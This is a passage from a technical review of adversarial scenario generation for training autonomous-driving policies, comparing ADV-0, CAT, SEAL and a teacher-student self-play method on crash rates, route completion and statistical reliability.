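CAT searches only for collisions, whereas ADV-0, the framework in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, searches for anything that lowers the ego vehicle's return. The driving reward counts progress along the route and adds a small bonus for speed. The ego vehicle also gains 10 points for arriving and loses 10 for crashing or leaving the road. An opponent can therefore succeed by blocking a junction until the ego vehicle stalls.

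When the developers ran selected attacks against a reacting ego policy, those chosen by estimated return caused failures other than collisions in 21 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for attacks chosen only for collisions. This could matter for ordinary driving, because a policy that stops at every sign of danger keeps losing return to an adversary that selects attacks by estimated return. That loss gives training a signal to correct excessive caution.

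ADV-0 also updates its forecasting model by preference learning. For each scene, ADV-0 pairs candidate paths that lie more than 2 meters apart and whose estimated returns differ by more than 5 points. The update makes the more harmful path in each pair more likely, relative to a frozen copy of the original model.

The developers trained policies with six reinforcement learning algorithms, using five random seeds for each. The results below are for unmodified recordings, averaged over the algorithms.

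| Training traffic | Crash rate | Route completion |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 20.9% | 69.2% |
| Rule-based attacks | 20.1% | 68.2% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 72.0% |
| ADV-0 without preference learning | 16.7% | 71.9% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 74.2% |

Without preference learning, ADV-0, like CAT, selects from the proposals of an unchanged forecasting model. The main difference is their measure of harm. ADV-0 targets the whole return, which lowered the crash rate by 1.6 points compared with CAT without changing route completion. Adding preference learning lowered the crash rate by another 0.8 points but raised route completion by 2.3 points.

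In a separate ablation, the average crash rate across five test conditions rose from 24.0 to 27.0 percent when the return estimate counted only collisions, which supports using the wider target. Four of those conditions contain attacks, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary traffic.

The averages over algorithms also hide large differences. The log-replay crash rates for each algorithm were:

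| Learning algorithm | Recordings only | CAT | ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 18.0% | 19.7% | 17.7% |
| PPO | 22.9% | 21.1% | 19.3% |
| PPO-Lag | 21.5% | 19.0% | 14.2% |
| SAC | 21.7% | 17.7% | 13.0% |
| SAC-Lag | 20.5% | 16.5% | 12.7% |
| TD3 | 21.0% | 16.0% | 18.7% |

With GRPO, CAT increased the crash rate by 1.7 percentage points and ADV-0 made almost no difference. With SAC, ADV-0 reduced crashes by 40 percent. With TD3, the algorithm in the original CAT experiment, ADV-0 did worse than CAT, and removing preference learning lowered its crash rate to 16.0 percent. ADV-0 beat training on recordings alone in all six cases, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the choice of learning algorithm, which is unrelated to the adversary.

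These results also weaken the earlier finding about rule-based attacks. In the original experiment, such attacks lowered the route completion of TD3 policies by 10.5 points. In the ADV-0 experiments, they lowered it by only 1.4 points, and the crash rate did not improve. Completion fell much more for PPO policies, from 69.7 to 60.8 percent. Implausible attacks can produce slow or timid driving, but they do not do so reliably.

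Mei and colleagues found that training with an unconstrained adversary reduced crashes on ordinary recordings, although they warn that unsolvable attacks teach excessive caution. The crash rate was 18.65 percent after training on recordings only, 15.95 percent with the unconstrained adversary, and 14.79 percent when they favored solvable scenes. Most of the reduction was therefore achieved without favoring solvable scenes.

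### Variety or hostility

Some of these gains may come from the added variety rather than the danger. A run of one million steps contains about 11,000 nine-second episodes, so a policy trained on 400 recordings drives each one at least 27 times on average. Because the recorded cars do the same thing every time, the policy could learn details of those scenes that are useless elsewhere, and any change to the opponent's path would interrupt this. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports that preference learning narrows the gap between training and test performance, which is consistent with less memorization.

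At high temperatures, ADV-0 favors harmful paths less strongly and approaches domain randomization, in which a simulator varies the training conditions without targeting the policy's weaknesses. In the paper's temperature study, a temperature of 0.1 worked best. Performance was worse near zero, probably because the attacks overwhelmed the policy early in training, and it was also worse at 5.

The result suggests that targeting weaknesses helps, because the high setting should have done at least as well if variety were all that mattered. However, even at a temperature of 5, the choice of path is far from random. A crash that prevents an arrival lowers the score by at least 20 points, so a path that causes one is still about 55 times as likely to be chosen as a path that lets the ego vehicle arrive. Preference learning may also have shifted the generator toward harmful paths. The study therefore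 compares stronger and weaker targeting, and variety could still account for part of the improvement over replay.

In the test against a reacting ego policy, even a randomly chosen candidate led to a crash in 31 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent for ADV-0's first choice, so a driver trained on random candidates would get plenty of practice at avoiding collisions. A cleaner experiment would train one policy on random paths from the original forecasting model and another on targeted attacks, for the same number of steps, and test both on ordinary recordings.

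Tuning the generator to the driving policy once does not guarantee a gain. In an additional TD3 experiment, the developers tuned the generator against the initial driving policy and then froze it. The resulting policy crashed in 37.8 percent of runs, averaged over the five test conditions, compared with 34.4 percent for training only on recordings and 25.5 percent for ADV-0 with continuing updates. Together with the results for fixed CAT attacks, this suggests that adaptation matters more than the mere presence of hostile cars.

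### Fine-tuning planners that imitate people

Unlike the policies discussed so far, which learned by trial and error from the start, PlanTF and SMART first learned by imitating recorded human drivers. Every second, each planner outputs a new path for a separate controller to follow. ADV-0 fine-tuned both planners in adversarial traffic and tested them on the unmodified recordings.

PlanTF's crash rate fell from 22.0 to 19.9 percent, and its route completion rose from 72.7 to 73.8 percent. SMART's crash rate fell from 25.5 to 23.0 percent, and its route completion rose from 68.6 to 70.5 percent. These gains are about as large as the reported spread across seeds. The effect was much larger against ADV-0's own attacks, where PlanTF's crash rate fell from 42.0 to 29.3 percent.

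The planners started with human driving habits that adversarial co-training could erode, so they are a better test of whether it harms everyday driving. The crash and completion figures show no decline, but they do not measure whether the planners still drive like people.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports a loss of efficiency. It scores each chosen plan over the next two seconds, with a penalty for departing from 10 meters per second. After fine-tuning, that penalty was 18.5 percent larger for PlanTF and 8.3 percent larger for SMART, which the paper attributes to more conservative speeds. Slower driving alone does not explain the change, because the plans also covered more distance in the two seconds. The progress part of the same score rose by 16 percent for PlanTF and 14 percent for SMART. Speeds that vary more widely around 10 meters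 per second would fit both results, and drivers behind might notice that variation. The comfort penalty, which covers acceleration and jerk, fell by more than a quarter for both planners.

The comparison also lacks a control. Fine-tuning exposed the planners to attacks, but it also rewarded them for progress, comfort and avoiding collisions, which pure imitation had not done. A third version, fine-tuned with the same reward on ordinary recordings, would show how much the attacks contributed.

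*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested end-to-end planners, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path. Training one of them, SparseDrive, on dangerous adversarial scenes generated for it did not change its collision rate on unmodified recordings of ordinary driving from the nuScenes dataset.

### What one hundred scenes can show

If a policy crashes in 20 percent of all scenes of a certain kind, its crash rate in a random sample of 100 such scenes has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2\times0.8/100}$, or 4 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 8 points in each direction.

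The papers report much smaller spreads, which measure how much results vary between training runs with different random seeds. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, give 0.9 points for CAT's crash rate of 13.4 percent. Averaging over more seeds reduces the effect of chance in training, but it cannot correct for an unusual set of test scenes.

Comparisons between policies are more precise than single crash rates because both policies drive the same scenes. The gain in precision depends on how often their results differ. In the CAT experiment, the two policies crashed in roughly 20 and 13 of the 100 scenes. CAT may have prevented seven crashes and caused none, or prevented 14 and caused seven. Two equally safe policies would produce a split at least that uneven 1.6 percent of the time in the first case and 19 percent of the time in the second.

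The average crash rates are identical in these two cases, but in the second, the adversarially trained policy fails in seven everyday scenes that the other policy handled safely. The average can therefore improve even when adversarial training does the damage that critics expect. Publishing the outcome of each scene would show which case occurred and would take almost no extra work.

Agreement between studies is stronger evidence than the error bars, especially where the studies used different test scenes. Most of the reported gaps between competing attack methods are only one or two points, and differences that small deserve little confidence. For example, preference learning improves the ADV-0 average by 0.8 points, which is less than one scene in 100.

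Checkpoint selection adds another uncertainty to the ADV-0 results. The developers saved versions of each policy during training and tested the one with the best validation performance. They split their 500 selected scenes into 400 for training and 100 for testing, which left none for validation, so they may have chosen checkpoints on the test scenes. That would make every method look somewhat better than it is, and it would favor methods whose performance fluctuates during training, because an unstable run's best checkpoint can perform far better than its average one.

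### Weak drivers have room to improve

A crash rate of 19.9 percent in nine-second scenes means roughly one crash for every 45 seconds of traffic. With CAT, there is one crash about every 67 seconds. The researchers chose scenes with complex interactions, so the rate would be lower in average traffic. Still, both policies crash too often to be used on a road, and the human drivers in the recordings drove through the same scenes without crashing.

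This limits what we can learn from the experiments about a trade-off between caution and progress. A policy that crashes this often still lacks basic skills, such as judging distances and braking in time, and hostile traffic gives it many chances to practice them. The trade-off should appear later, when a policy has mastered those skills and must decide whether to take a gap that is almost certainly safe. Training in hostile traffic could therefore improve both crash rates and progress for weak drivers, even if it would make a good driver too timid.

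*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports a lower crash rate for GRPO without an adversary than for CAT with GRPO, PPO or PPO-Lag. Changing the learning algorithm could thus matter as much as adding an adversary. More recordings, a better reward or longer training might also close part of the gap, so a convincing test of adversarial training would start from a policy that these changes could no longer improve.

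### Traffic that does not react

Replayed cars cannot brake for the ego vehicle, and results from Zhang and colleagues give some indication of how much this matters. In their unmodified test scenes, the recorded human driver's path led to no crashes, while a rule-based IDM driver crashed in 34 percent. IDM probably caused some of these crashes, since it responds only to the car ahead. In others, a replayed car may have driven into the ego vehicle because the ego vehicle was not where the human driver had been. In a similar test in the ADV-0 experiments, an IDM driver crashed in 19 percent of scenes, so the details of the setup also have a large effect.

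The CAT crash rate includes the false rear-end crashes that log replay can produce when a policy drives cautiously, so adversarial training could improve safety more than the tables show.

The bias could also favor adversarially trained policies. In log replay, an ordinary car that holds its course through the ego vehicle's position behaves much like an attacker, though its driver intended no attack. CAT and ADV-0 give a policy extra practice against cars that follow a fixed path and never give way, which should help in a test where no car gives way either. Some of the improvement on ordinary traffic may therefore come from skill at avoiding cars that don't react, which is an artifact of the simulator, and that skill would help less among drivers who brake.

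Repeating the test with reactive traffic would help to separate these effects. The ADV-0 developers used reactive traffic only in recorded scenes that they had selected for danger. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* gives a reason not to assume that results from replayed and reactive traffic would agree. One of its training sets gave the planner DiffusionDrive its best collision rate on replayed attacks, where the planner's decisions did not affect what happened next. When its decisions controlled the car, the same planner crashed in 38.8 percent of tests, no better than before training.

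Log replay also doesn't show how the ego vehicle affects other people. A policy could halve its crash rate in these tests yet drive in a way that would force every driver around it to react in real traffic, and neither crash rate nor route completion would measure that effect.

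## Tests on dangerous situations found in real recordings

A policy may survive more attacks because it has become better at avoiding collisions, or because it has learned how one generator attacks. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* reports that policies tend to do best against attacks from the generator they trained with. Policies trained on CAT or rule-based attacks lost more performance than others when the attacks came from a different generator. Having learned a generator's attack patterns doesn't help a policy in dangerous situations that people produced.

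Dangerous situations from real recordings also differ from generated ones. *SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2025) tested the same set of drivers in several kinds of traffic. In hard scenes from real recordings, the ego vehicle's collisions happened at an average relative speed of 2.2 meters per second, and none was head-on. Under CAT attacks, the average was 4.1 meters per second, and the head-on rate was 7 percent.

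### Finding the hard scenes

Searching for near misses would overlook many dangerous situations, because a driver who brakes early for a hazard may never come close to a collision. *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) therefore scores each road user twice and keeps the higher score. The first score uses the recorded path and rises with speed, hard acceleration, unusual movement and signs of conflict such as a short time to collision. The second uses a path that continues along the lane at constant speed, as a distracted driver might, while everyone else moves as recorded.

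The researchers scored about 170,000 WOMD scenes, held out the highest-scoring 20 percent, and trained a leading forecasting model on the rest. The model's predicted paths hit other road users more than twice as often in the held-out scenes, with 0.100 collisions per path compared with 0.044. The scoring seems to find scenes that are harder to handle.

### The SEAL experiment

SEAL is also a training method that tries to make the adversary less crude. A forecasting model proposes 32 paths for the adversary, as in CAT. A neural network then predicts how close each path would bring the two vehicles and how far it would push the ego vehicle off its earlier course. An attack that forces a swerve or hard braking therefore scores well even without a collision.

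The hostile car first follows the chosen path. Shortly before the expected moment of greatest risk, a policy that reacts to the ego vehicle takes over. This policy strings together skills, which are one-second sequences of steering and acceleration, and favors those that led to collisions or near misses. The program learned the skills from simulated IDM drivers, though the paper calls them human-like because people also drive by combining maneuvers.

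Stoler and colleagues trained policies on 400 ordinary WOMD scenes and made attacks more frequent as training went on. They compared SEAL with CAT, GOOSE, and no adversary. GOOSE is an adversary that uses reinforcement learning to reshape the hostile car's recorded path. They tested the policies on 100 ordinary scenes and 100 hard ones from SafeShift, all unmodified and with traffic that did not react. In the hard scenes, the ego vehicle replaced whichever of two interacting road users had the higher danger score.

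| Training | Ordinary: success | Ordinary: crash | Ordinary: off road | Hard: success | Hard: crash | Hard: off road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (recorded human path) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| No adversary | 48% | 21% | 28% | 28% | 38% | 33% |
| GOOSE | 44% | 23% | 34% | 19% | 42% | 36% |
| CAT | 50% | 15% | 36% | 24% | 38% | 37% |
| SEAL | 59% | 15% | 27% | 38% | 29% | 33% |

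Success means arriving safely, and "off road" includes crossing a yellow median line. Each figure is a median over four training runs, so the three rates may not add up to 100.

Compared with training without an adversary, CAT lowered the crash rate by 14 points against its own attacks and by 6 points on ordinary recordings, but made no difference in recorded situations where people had created the danger. SEAL matched the first two reductions and also lowered the crash rate by 9 points in the dangerous situations. Skill learned against an adversary can therefore carry over to real danger, but a good result on ordinary recordings does not show that it will.

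The off-road column also matters for CAT's result on ordinary traffic. About six fewer runs in 100 ended in a crash, but about eight more ended off the road, and the success rate barely changed. A policy that swerves away from every approaching car would produce this pattern. Leaving the road also ends the run, so part of the drop in crashes may come from runs that ended before a crash could happen. The CAT policies in other studies used different learning algorithms and may not have this problem, but a crash rate alone would not reveal it.

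One of the paper's examples shows the hesitation that critics of worst-case training expect. In a hard merging scene, the CAT-trained policy started to merge late and slowed down, and the car behind ran into it. That car was following its recorded path and could not brake, so a real driver might have prevented the collision. In the same scene, the SEAL-trained policy merged into a large enough gap.

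The recorded human path failed in 3 percent of the hard scenes, which Stoler and colleagues attribute to the limits of re-simulation. Errors in rebuilding the scenes therefore explain little of the gap between the human drivers and the policies. Poor basic driving explains more of it, since about a third of the hard-scene runs ended off the road under every training method. SafeShift's high-scoring scenes include U-turns and large intersections, which are hard to steer through even when nobody does anything dangerous.

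### How secure SEAL's lead is

*RCG*, by researchers from the same group at Carnegie Mellon University, reports the same comparison as means over four runs. Success in the hard scenes was 29.0 percent for policies trained without an adversary, 29.5 percent with CAT and 36.5 percent with SEAL. CAT no longer appears worse than training without an adversary, as it did in the medians, but it still brought no real improvement.

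SEAL's lead of 7.5 points is less certain than it looks from the medians. Its success rate had a standard deviation of 10.2 points between runs, compared with 4.9 for the policies trained without an adversary. The difference between the two averages therefore has a standard error of about 5.7 points, so chance could plausibly explain the lead.

*RCG* also tested a way to make attacks more like real accidents. It extracted the movements of 385 road users from surveillance videos of 144 crashes and used them to refine a model that rates how closely a proposed attack resembles unsafe driving by real people. When SEAL's attacks were chosen with this model, average success in the hard scenes stayed at 36.5 percent, but the standard deviation fell to 3.3 points. This put SEAL about 2.5 standard errors ahead of training without an adversary, the strongest evidence in either paper that adversarial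 training helps with real danger. With CAT, the same change raised hard-scene success from 29.5 to 33.2 percent.

The benefit may come from discouraging overreaction. In one unmodified hard scene, a car merged toward the ego vehicle. The policy trained with plain SEAL reacted so strongly that it hit a different vehicle, while the policy trained on crash-like attacks avoided both. Averaged over all seven test settings, most of which used generated attacks, training on crash-like attacks hardly changed either method's crash rate but made the ego vehicle leave the road less often.

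### Whether the ego vehicle drives less like a person

Stoler and colleagues also measured how much each policy's driving differed from recorded human driving. They made histograms of the ego vehicle's turning rate, acceleration and time off the road, and computed the Wasserstein distance between each histogram and its human counterpart. This distance measures how much of one histogram must move, and how far, to turn it into the other, so lower values mean more human-like driving.

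| Measure | Recorded human path | No adversary | GOOSE | CAT | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning rate | 0.014 | 0.147 | 0.152 | 0.154 | 0.146 |
| Acceleration | 0.269 | 3.041 | 3.052 | 3.050 | 3.074 |
| Off road | 0.004 | 0.252 | 0.312 | 0.374 | 0.270 |

Adding an adversary made the ego vehicle's acceleration at most about 1 percent less human-like and changed its turning rate by at most 5 percent. By these measures, adversarial training did little to make the vehicle move less like a person. The clear exception was CAT's off-road score, which was 48 percent worse than without an adversary, meaning that the vehicle left the road more often.

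Even without an adversary, however, the policy did not drive much like a person. Its acceleration was 11 times as far from human driving as the replayed human path's was. An experiment starting with a policy that already drove like a person would better test whether attacks make its driving less human.

The scores also average over five test settings, three of which contain generated attacks, so they do not measure driving in ordinary traffic alone. A histogram omits context, so a car that brakes hard on an empty road and fails to brake at a crossing could have the same acceleration histogram as a careful driver, although the people around it would find it much harder to predict.

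### ADV-0's long-tail sets

The developers of ADV-0, which selects attacks by their effect on the ego vehicle's whole return, searched another 500 WOMD segments that they had not used in training. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* gives four rules for selecting scenes:

- The time to collision between the ego vehicle and any object fell below 0.4 seconds (7.4 percent of scenes).
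- The post-encroachment time between two road users at the same spot was under 1.0 second (3.4 percent).
- Someone braked harder than 4 meters per second squared, or jerk exceeded 4 meters per second cubed (3.2 percent).
- The paths belonged to one of the two rarest of ten clusters of similar movements (5.2 percent).

If the percentages refer to the 500 segments, the four sets contain about 37, 17, 16 and 26 scenes. The developers ran each trained policy through these scenes twice, once with replayed traffic and once with reactive traffic that followed IDM and MOBIL, a rule for changing lanes. The figures below weight each set equally.

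| Training | Traffic | Near-miss rate | Minimum time to collision | Mean jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | Reactive | 63% | 0.99 s | 1.65 |
| CAT | Reactive | 83% | 0.83 s | 1.88 |
| Rule-based attacks | Reactive | 74% | 0.86 s | 2.13 |
| Recordings only | Reactive | 90% | 0.59 s | 2.78 |
| ADV-0 | Replayed | 61% | 1.53 s | 1.62 |
| CAT | Replayed | 75% | 1.42 s | 1.98 |
| Rule-based attacks | Replayed | 69% | 1.60 s | 2.20 |
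| Recordings only | Replayed | 85% | 0.98 s | 2.72 |

All three kinds of adversarial training outperformed training with recordings alone on every measure in both kinds of traffic. ADV-0 reduced mean jerk by about 40 percent in both. This smoother driving is notable because one might expect an overcautious policy to brake abruptly.

The paper doesn't report crash rates or route completion for these sets, so its near-miss rates are hard to interpret. It defines a near miss as a run without a collision in which the time to collision falls below 1 second or the distance falls below half a meter. A policy could lower its near-miss rate by crashing more often. The longer times to collision make that an unlikely explanation for ADV-0's advantage, but only crash rates could rule it out.

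Under this definition, if 90 percent of the runs with the recordings-only policy were near misses, at most about 10 percent can have been crashes. Yet policies trained the same way crashed in 21 percent of ordinary test scenes. Either crashes were less frequent in the dangerous scenes than in the ordinary ones, or the developers calculated the near-miss rate differently, perhaps by leaving out runs that ended in a crash.

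Without route completion figures, slow driving could account for some of the gains, because a slow car has low jerk and plenty of time before any collision. For example, policies trained against rule-based attacks had fewer near misses in these tests than policies trained with CAT, but they crashed more on ordinary recordings and sometimes covered much less of the route.

### Reactive and replayed traffic

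ADV-0's near-miss rate was 24 points below that of the recordings-only policy in replayed traffic, where the other cars cannot react, and 26 points below it in reactive traffic. This suggests that ADV-0's advantage does not come only from skill at avoiding unresponsive cars, which should help less once the other cars respond. CAT's advantage did shrink, from 10 points in replayed traffic to 6.5 in reactive traffic.

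The four training methods rank in the same order in replayed and reactive traffic by both near misses and jerk. Only the ranking by minimum time to collision changes, with rule-based attacks ahead of ADV-0 in replayed traffic. This difference comes entirely from the roughly 17 scenes with a short post-encroachment time, where the rule-based average was 3.55 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.50. Over the other three sets, ADV-0 leads with 1.19 seconds against 0.95 in replayed traffic and 1.16 against 1.02 in reactive traffic.

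All four policies had more near misses in reactive traffic, although cars that brake for the ego vehicle should make driving safer. Braking may have turned some crashes into near misses. IDM cars may also reach crossings at different times from the recorded cars and come into conflict with the ego vehicle there. Crash rates would again help to tell these explanations apart.

In the set with a time to collision under 0.4 seconds, every recorded driver had a near miss by the paper's definition, because the set includes only such scenes. ADV-0's near-miss rate there was 65 percent in reactive traffic, which would be alarming in everyday traffic but is lower than the recorded drivers' 100 percent.

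The ADV-0 policy improved a great deal but still drove roughly. In reactive traffic, avoiding a collision would have required braking harder than 6 meters per second squared during 34 percent of the driving time, compared with 70 percent for the recordings-only policy. The 95th percentile of its jerk was 5.1 meters per second cubed, above the level the developers used to identify unusually harsh driving in the recordings.

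### Dangers that somebody survived

Selecting scenes by what happened in a recording avoids the bias of a generator but introduces another, because almost all recorded drivers avoided a crash. Even in SafeShift's high-scoring scenes, the recorded paths averaged 0.017 collisions each, compared with 0.005 in the remaining scenes. The ADV-0 paper describes its sets as unbiased, but they also have this selection bias.

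The rule based on time to collision shows how strong this selection can be. With 0.4 seconds left, a driver who brakes instantly at 8 meters per second squared can avoid a collision only if the closing speed is below 6.4 meters per second, or 23 kilometers per hour. At higher speeds, someone must steer away or the two paths must already be separating. The set will therefore contain many slow encounters and close passes, but few of the fast conflicts that cause deaths.

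An advantage of testing on recorded dangerous situations that ended without a crash is that a crash was avoidable, which generated attacks don't guarantee. But avoiding it may have depended on the other driver. If that driver swerved, log replay repeats the swerve whatever the ego vehicle does, and the policy may get credit for the other driver's reaction. SafeShift's second score reduces this problem in the SEAL tests because it favors scenes that would have become dangerous if the road user whom the ego vehicle replaces had carried on as before.

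These results come from two research groups, each testing its own methods. Mei and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the ADV-0 paper, tested their method on ordinary recordings and generated attacks. Both groups use WOMD and the MetaDrive simulator, so each could run its trained policies on the other's hard scenes with little extra work. Adding crash rates and route completion to the ADV-0 tests would show whether its policies avoid real danger by driving better or by completing less of the route.

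## Studies that measure ordinary and dangerous driving side by side

Training against an adversary can make a policy safer in emergencies but more dangerous in everyday traffic. To detect this, researchers have to test the same policy in both kinds of scene. It also helps if the policy already drives well, since a weak policy's everyday driving has little room to get worse. In *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024) tested a policy that already drove well in both kinds of scene. They worked at Waabi, a Canadian self-driving company, and at the University of Toronto, and are not the group that developed CAT.

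### A teacher that has to solve its own scenes

Their method trains two policies together, a teacher and a student. The teacher drives some of the cars in a recorded scene and tries to make the student's cars collide. The teacher then drives every car from the same starting point, and it loses reward if any of them collide. Its total reward is

$$R_T=C(\pi_{TS},\mathcal{S})-C(\pi_T,N)+\beta\left[I(\pi_T)+I(\pi_{TS})\right]$$

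$C$ is the expected number of collisions. The first term counts the student's cars, $\mathcal{S}$, when teacher and student share the scene, and the second counts all $N$ cars when the teacher drives alone. $I$ is the log-likelihood of the resulting traffic under human driving data, and $\beta$ sets how much that matters. (The paper's formula for $I$ has an extra minus sign that contradicts its own description.)

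If the teacher rams a student's car from a blind spot, it gains 1 from the first term. The teacher also crashes when it drives the student's car itself, so it loses 1 from the second term and gains nothing overall. If the teacher causes a crash by cutting in sharply, but could have braked in time in the student's place, it keeps the full point.

The student's reward is $R_S=-C(\pi_{TS},\mathcal{S})+\beta I(\pi_{TS})$. Both players gain from human-like traffic, so this is not the zero-sum game of ordinary adversarial training.

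When the teacher drives every car, its hostile car could still detect that the teacher also drives the victim and steer away at the last moment, which would make an impossible scene look solvable. The researchers prevent this in two ways. They split the teacher into an adversary and a demonstrator. The demonstrator has the same network design as the student and receives no information about which cars are hostile. They also record the hostile cars' actions in one of the two runs and repeat them in the other, so that the student and demonstrator face the same attack.

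Theorem 1 applies once the two players reach a Nash equilibrium. It covers any scene that has a collision-free solution and is more human-like, by a set margin, than the scenes the two players produce together. The student collides in such a scene only if every solution is much less human-like than the collision. With $\beta=0.5$, every solution would have to be less than about one seventh as likely as the collision.

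The proof is by contradiction. If the teacher earned more than a certain amount, the student could do better by copying the teacher. If the student failed a scene that the theorem covers, the teacher could earn more than that amount by producing the scene. Either would contradict the equilibrium.

Most ordinary traffic should be human-like enough for the theorem to apply, so the result concerns everyday collisions as well as emergencies. But the theorem assumes policies that can represent any behavior, and it sets no minimum for progress or comfort. The actual program measures likelihood by distance from the recorded paths, so "human-like" means close to what happened in that recording.

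### Results in dangerous and ordinary traffic

The researchers tested each policy on more than 100 hand-designed highway scenes with scripted dangers, such as an aggressive cut-in, a car ahead braking hard, or a car stopped on the shoulder. For ordinary driving, they used over 1,000 highway recordings with ramps, forks and merges. They trained the policies only on the highway recordings and did not adjust them for the scripted scenes. They also trained and tested separate policies on Argoverse 2, a public collection of city recordings.

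| Training | Dangerous scenes: collisions | Highway: collisions | City: collisions | Highway: final distance from recorded position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 40.4% | 1.88% | 1.02% | 5.7 m |
| Imitation with a collision penalty | 26.7% | 0.37% | 0.33% | 5.8 m |
| Imitation, then hard recordings | 27.8% | 4.34% | 2.02% | 6.5 m |
| Self-play | 13.7% | 0.99% | 8.12% | 20.2 m |
| KING adversary | 12.7% | 1.42% | 1.16% | 5.8 m |
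| Teacher and student | 8.2% | 0.00% | 0.24% | 5.8 m |

KING, an earlier attack method, uses the equations of vehicle motion to calculate how small changes in a hostile car's steering and acceleration would bring it closer to a collision, then improves the attack step by step. The researchers trained the KING policy on an equal mix of ordinary scenes and attacks, using the same losses as for the policy with a collision penalty, so comparing the two policies nearly isolates the effect of the adversary.

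Adversarial training more than halved collisions in dangerous scenes, but it nearly quadrupled them on ordinary highways and more than tripled them in the city. The highway figures varied by only 0.05 and 0.21 points across three training runs, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the increase. Adversarial training usually reduced ordinary crashes for the weaker drivers in the WOMD experiments, but the Waabi result suggests that a more competent driver can lose some of what it has learned.

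Such a loss may also come from concentrating training on any narrow set of hard cases. When the researchers fine-tuned the plain imitation policy on recorded scenes it had failed, none of which contained an adversary, its collision rate in ordinary highway driving rose from 1.88 to 4.34 percent. The KING policy was also trained on fewer ordinary scenes than its counterpart, which could account for part of its decline.

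The teacher-student method beat the collision penalty in all three settings, so the loss is not inevitable even for a fairly good driver. The researchers tried several weights for the penalty, and their method gave a better trade-off between dangerous and ordinary driving than any of them.

The highway test's count of zero collisions is less impressive because the policy under test drove every vehicle in the scene. A policy could coordinate well with copies of itself, which behave the same way, but poorly with people. In the city test, replayed cars drove alongside the controlled ones, and the collision rate was 0.24 percent. A count of zero also has a margin of error, since even 1,000 independent trials without a collision would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.3 percent.

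### Removing the limits on the teacher

The researchers then removed the solvability and realism terms from the teacher's reward, separately and together. The rest of the method stayed the same.

| Solvability term | Realism term | Dangerous scenes: collisions | Highway: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 16.4% | 2.48% |
| Yes | No | 18.6% | 2.33% |
| No | Yes | 2.1% | 1.75% |
| Yes | Yes | 8.8% | 0.00% |

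(The last row repeats the full method, whose dangerous-scene figure in the main comparison was 8.2 percent.)

When the teacher was rewarded for realism but not solvability, its student did better in dangerous scenes than the student trained with the full method, but much worse on ordinary highways. The paper describes this student as overly cautious, making unnecessary and extreme evasive maneuvers. This is direct evidence of a trade-off because only the teacher's reward changed. The timid policy in the gap game only loses time, but this student's caution caused collisions, since a car that swerves away from a harmless vehicle can hit another one.

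Adding the solvability term eliminated collisions in ordinary driving but raised the collision rate in dangerous driving from 2.1 to 8.8 percent. The trade-off therefore remained, but the student was better suited to everyday traffic and still far safer in an emergency than one trained by imitation with a collision penalty.

Requiring the teacher to solve its own scenes did little good without a constraint on realism. The teacher could create strange scenes and solve them with equally strange maneuvers, and training on such scenes did not transfer even to the scripted dangerous scenarios.

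Removing both safeguards against cheating had a similar but milder effect than removing the solvability term. Collisions fell to 1.3 percent in dangerous scenes and rose to 0.29 percent on highways. The student trained by this less restricted teacher still had fewer collisions in both settings than imitation with a collision penalty, which had 26.7 percent in dangerous scenes and 0.37 percent on highways. The paper describes removing the safeguards as greatly worsening ordinary driving, which is true in comparison with the full method. With either safeguard alone, the collision rates were 12.4 percent in dangerous scenes and less than 0.1 percent on highways.

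The KING result shows that the kind of solvability matters too. Ordinary driving got worse even though the researchers kept the attacks close to recorded paths and required each attack that caused a collision to have a physically possible escape. The search for an escape could use the hostile car's whole path. Waabi's demonstrator instead has to drive through the scene with the same kind of network as the student, so its solutions should be easier for the student to learn.

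### Which loss matters more

How much ordinary safety a policy should give up depends on how often danger occurs. Suppose a share $p$ of all scenes resembles the scripted dangers and the rest resembles the highway recordings. The student trained without solvability has fewer collisions overall than the student of the full method only if

$$2.14p+1.75(1-p)<8.78p$$

This requires $p$ to exceed about 21 percent. The threshold is about 4 percent for the student whose teacher could cheat and about 7 percent for the KING policy compared with the collision penalty.

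*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* cites an estimate that safety-critical interactions make up less than 0.03 percent of real driving time, far below all of these shares. At 0.03 percent, the KING policy would collide in 1.42 percent of scenes and the policy with a collision penalty in 0.38 percent. The adversary's large benefit in emergencies would hardly affect the overall collision rate.

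This calculation is rough because the highway test counts collisions among all the cars, the dangerous scenes test a single car, and neither rate accounts for severity. A designer might reasonably accept several scrapes to prevent one fatal crash. Still, a method that raises the ordinary collision rate by one percentage point needs a very large benefit elsewhere to justify it.

### The same lessons in two driving systems

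Up to this point, the policies received the exact positions of all the cars. The researchers then used the trained teacher to generate training scenarios for two complete driving systems that rely on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. An expert planner with perfect information drove the ego vehicle through the teacher's attacks, and each system learned from the planner's driving. This part of the study is not co-training, because the attacks did not adapt to the system being trained.

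The object-based system detects individual vehicles and predicts where each will go. The object-free system estimates the probability that each patch of road will be occupied. Both then score a set of possible paths and choose the one that scores best. In the ordinary test, other cars kept to their recorded paths but could change speed in response to the ego vehicle.

| System | Training data | Dangerous scenes: collisions | Highway: collisions | Highway: progress | Highway: acceleration |
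|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert planner | None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 483 | 0.25 |
| Object-based | Ordinary traffic | 58.3% | 0.0% | 498 | 0.14 |
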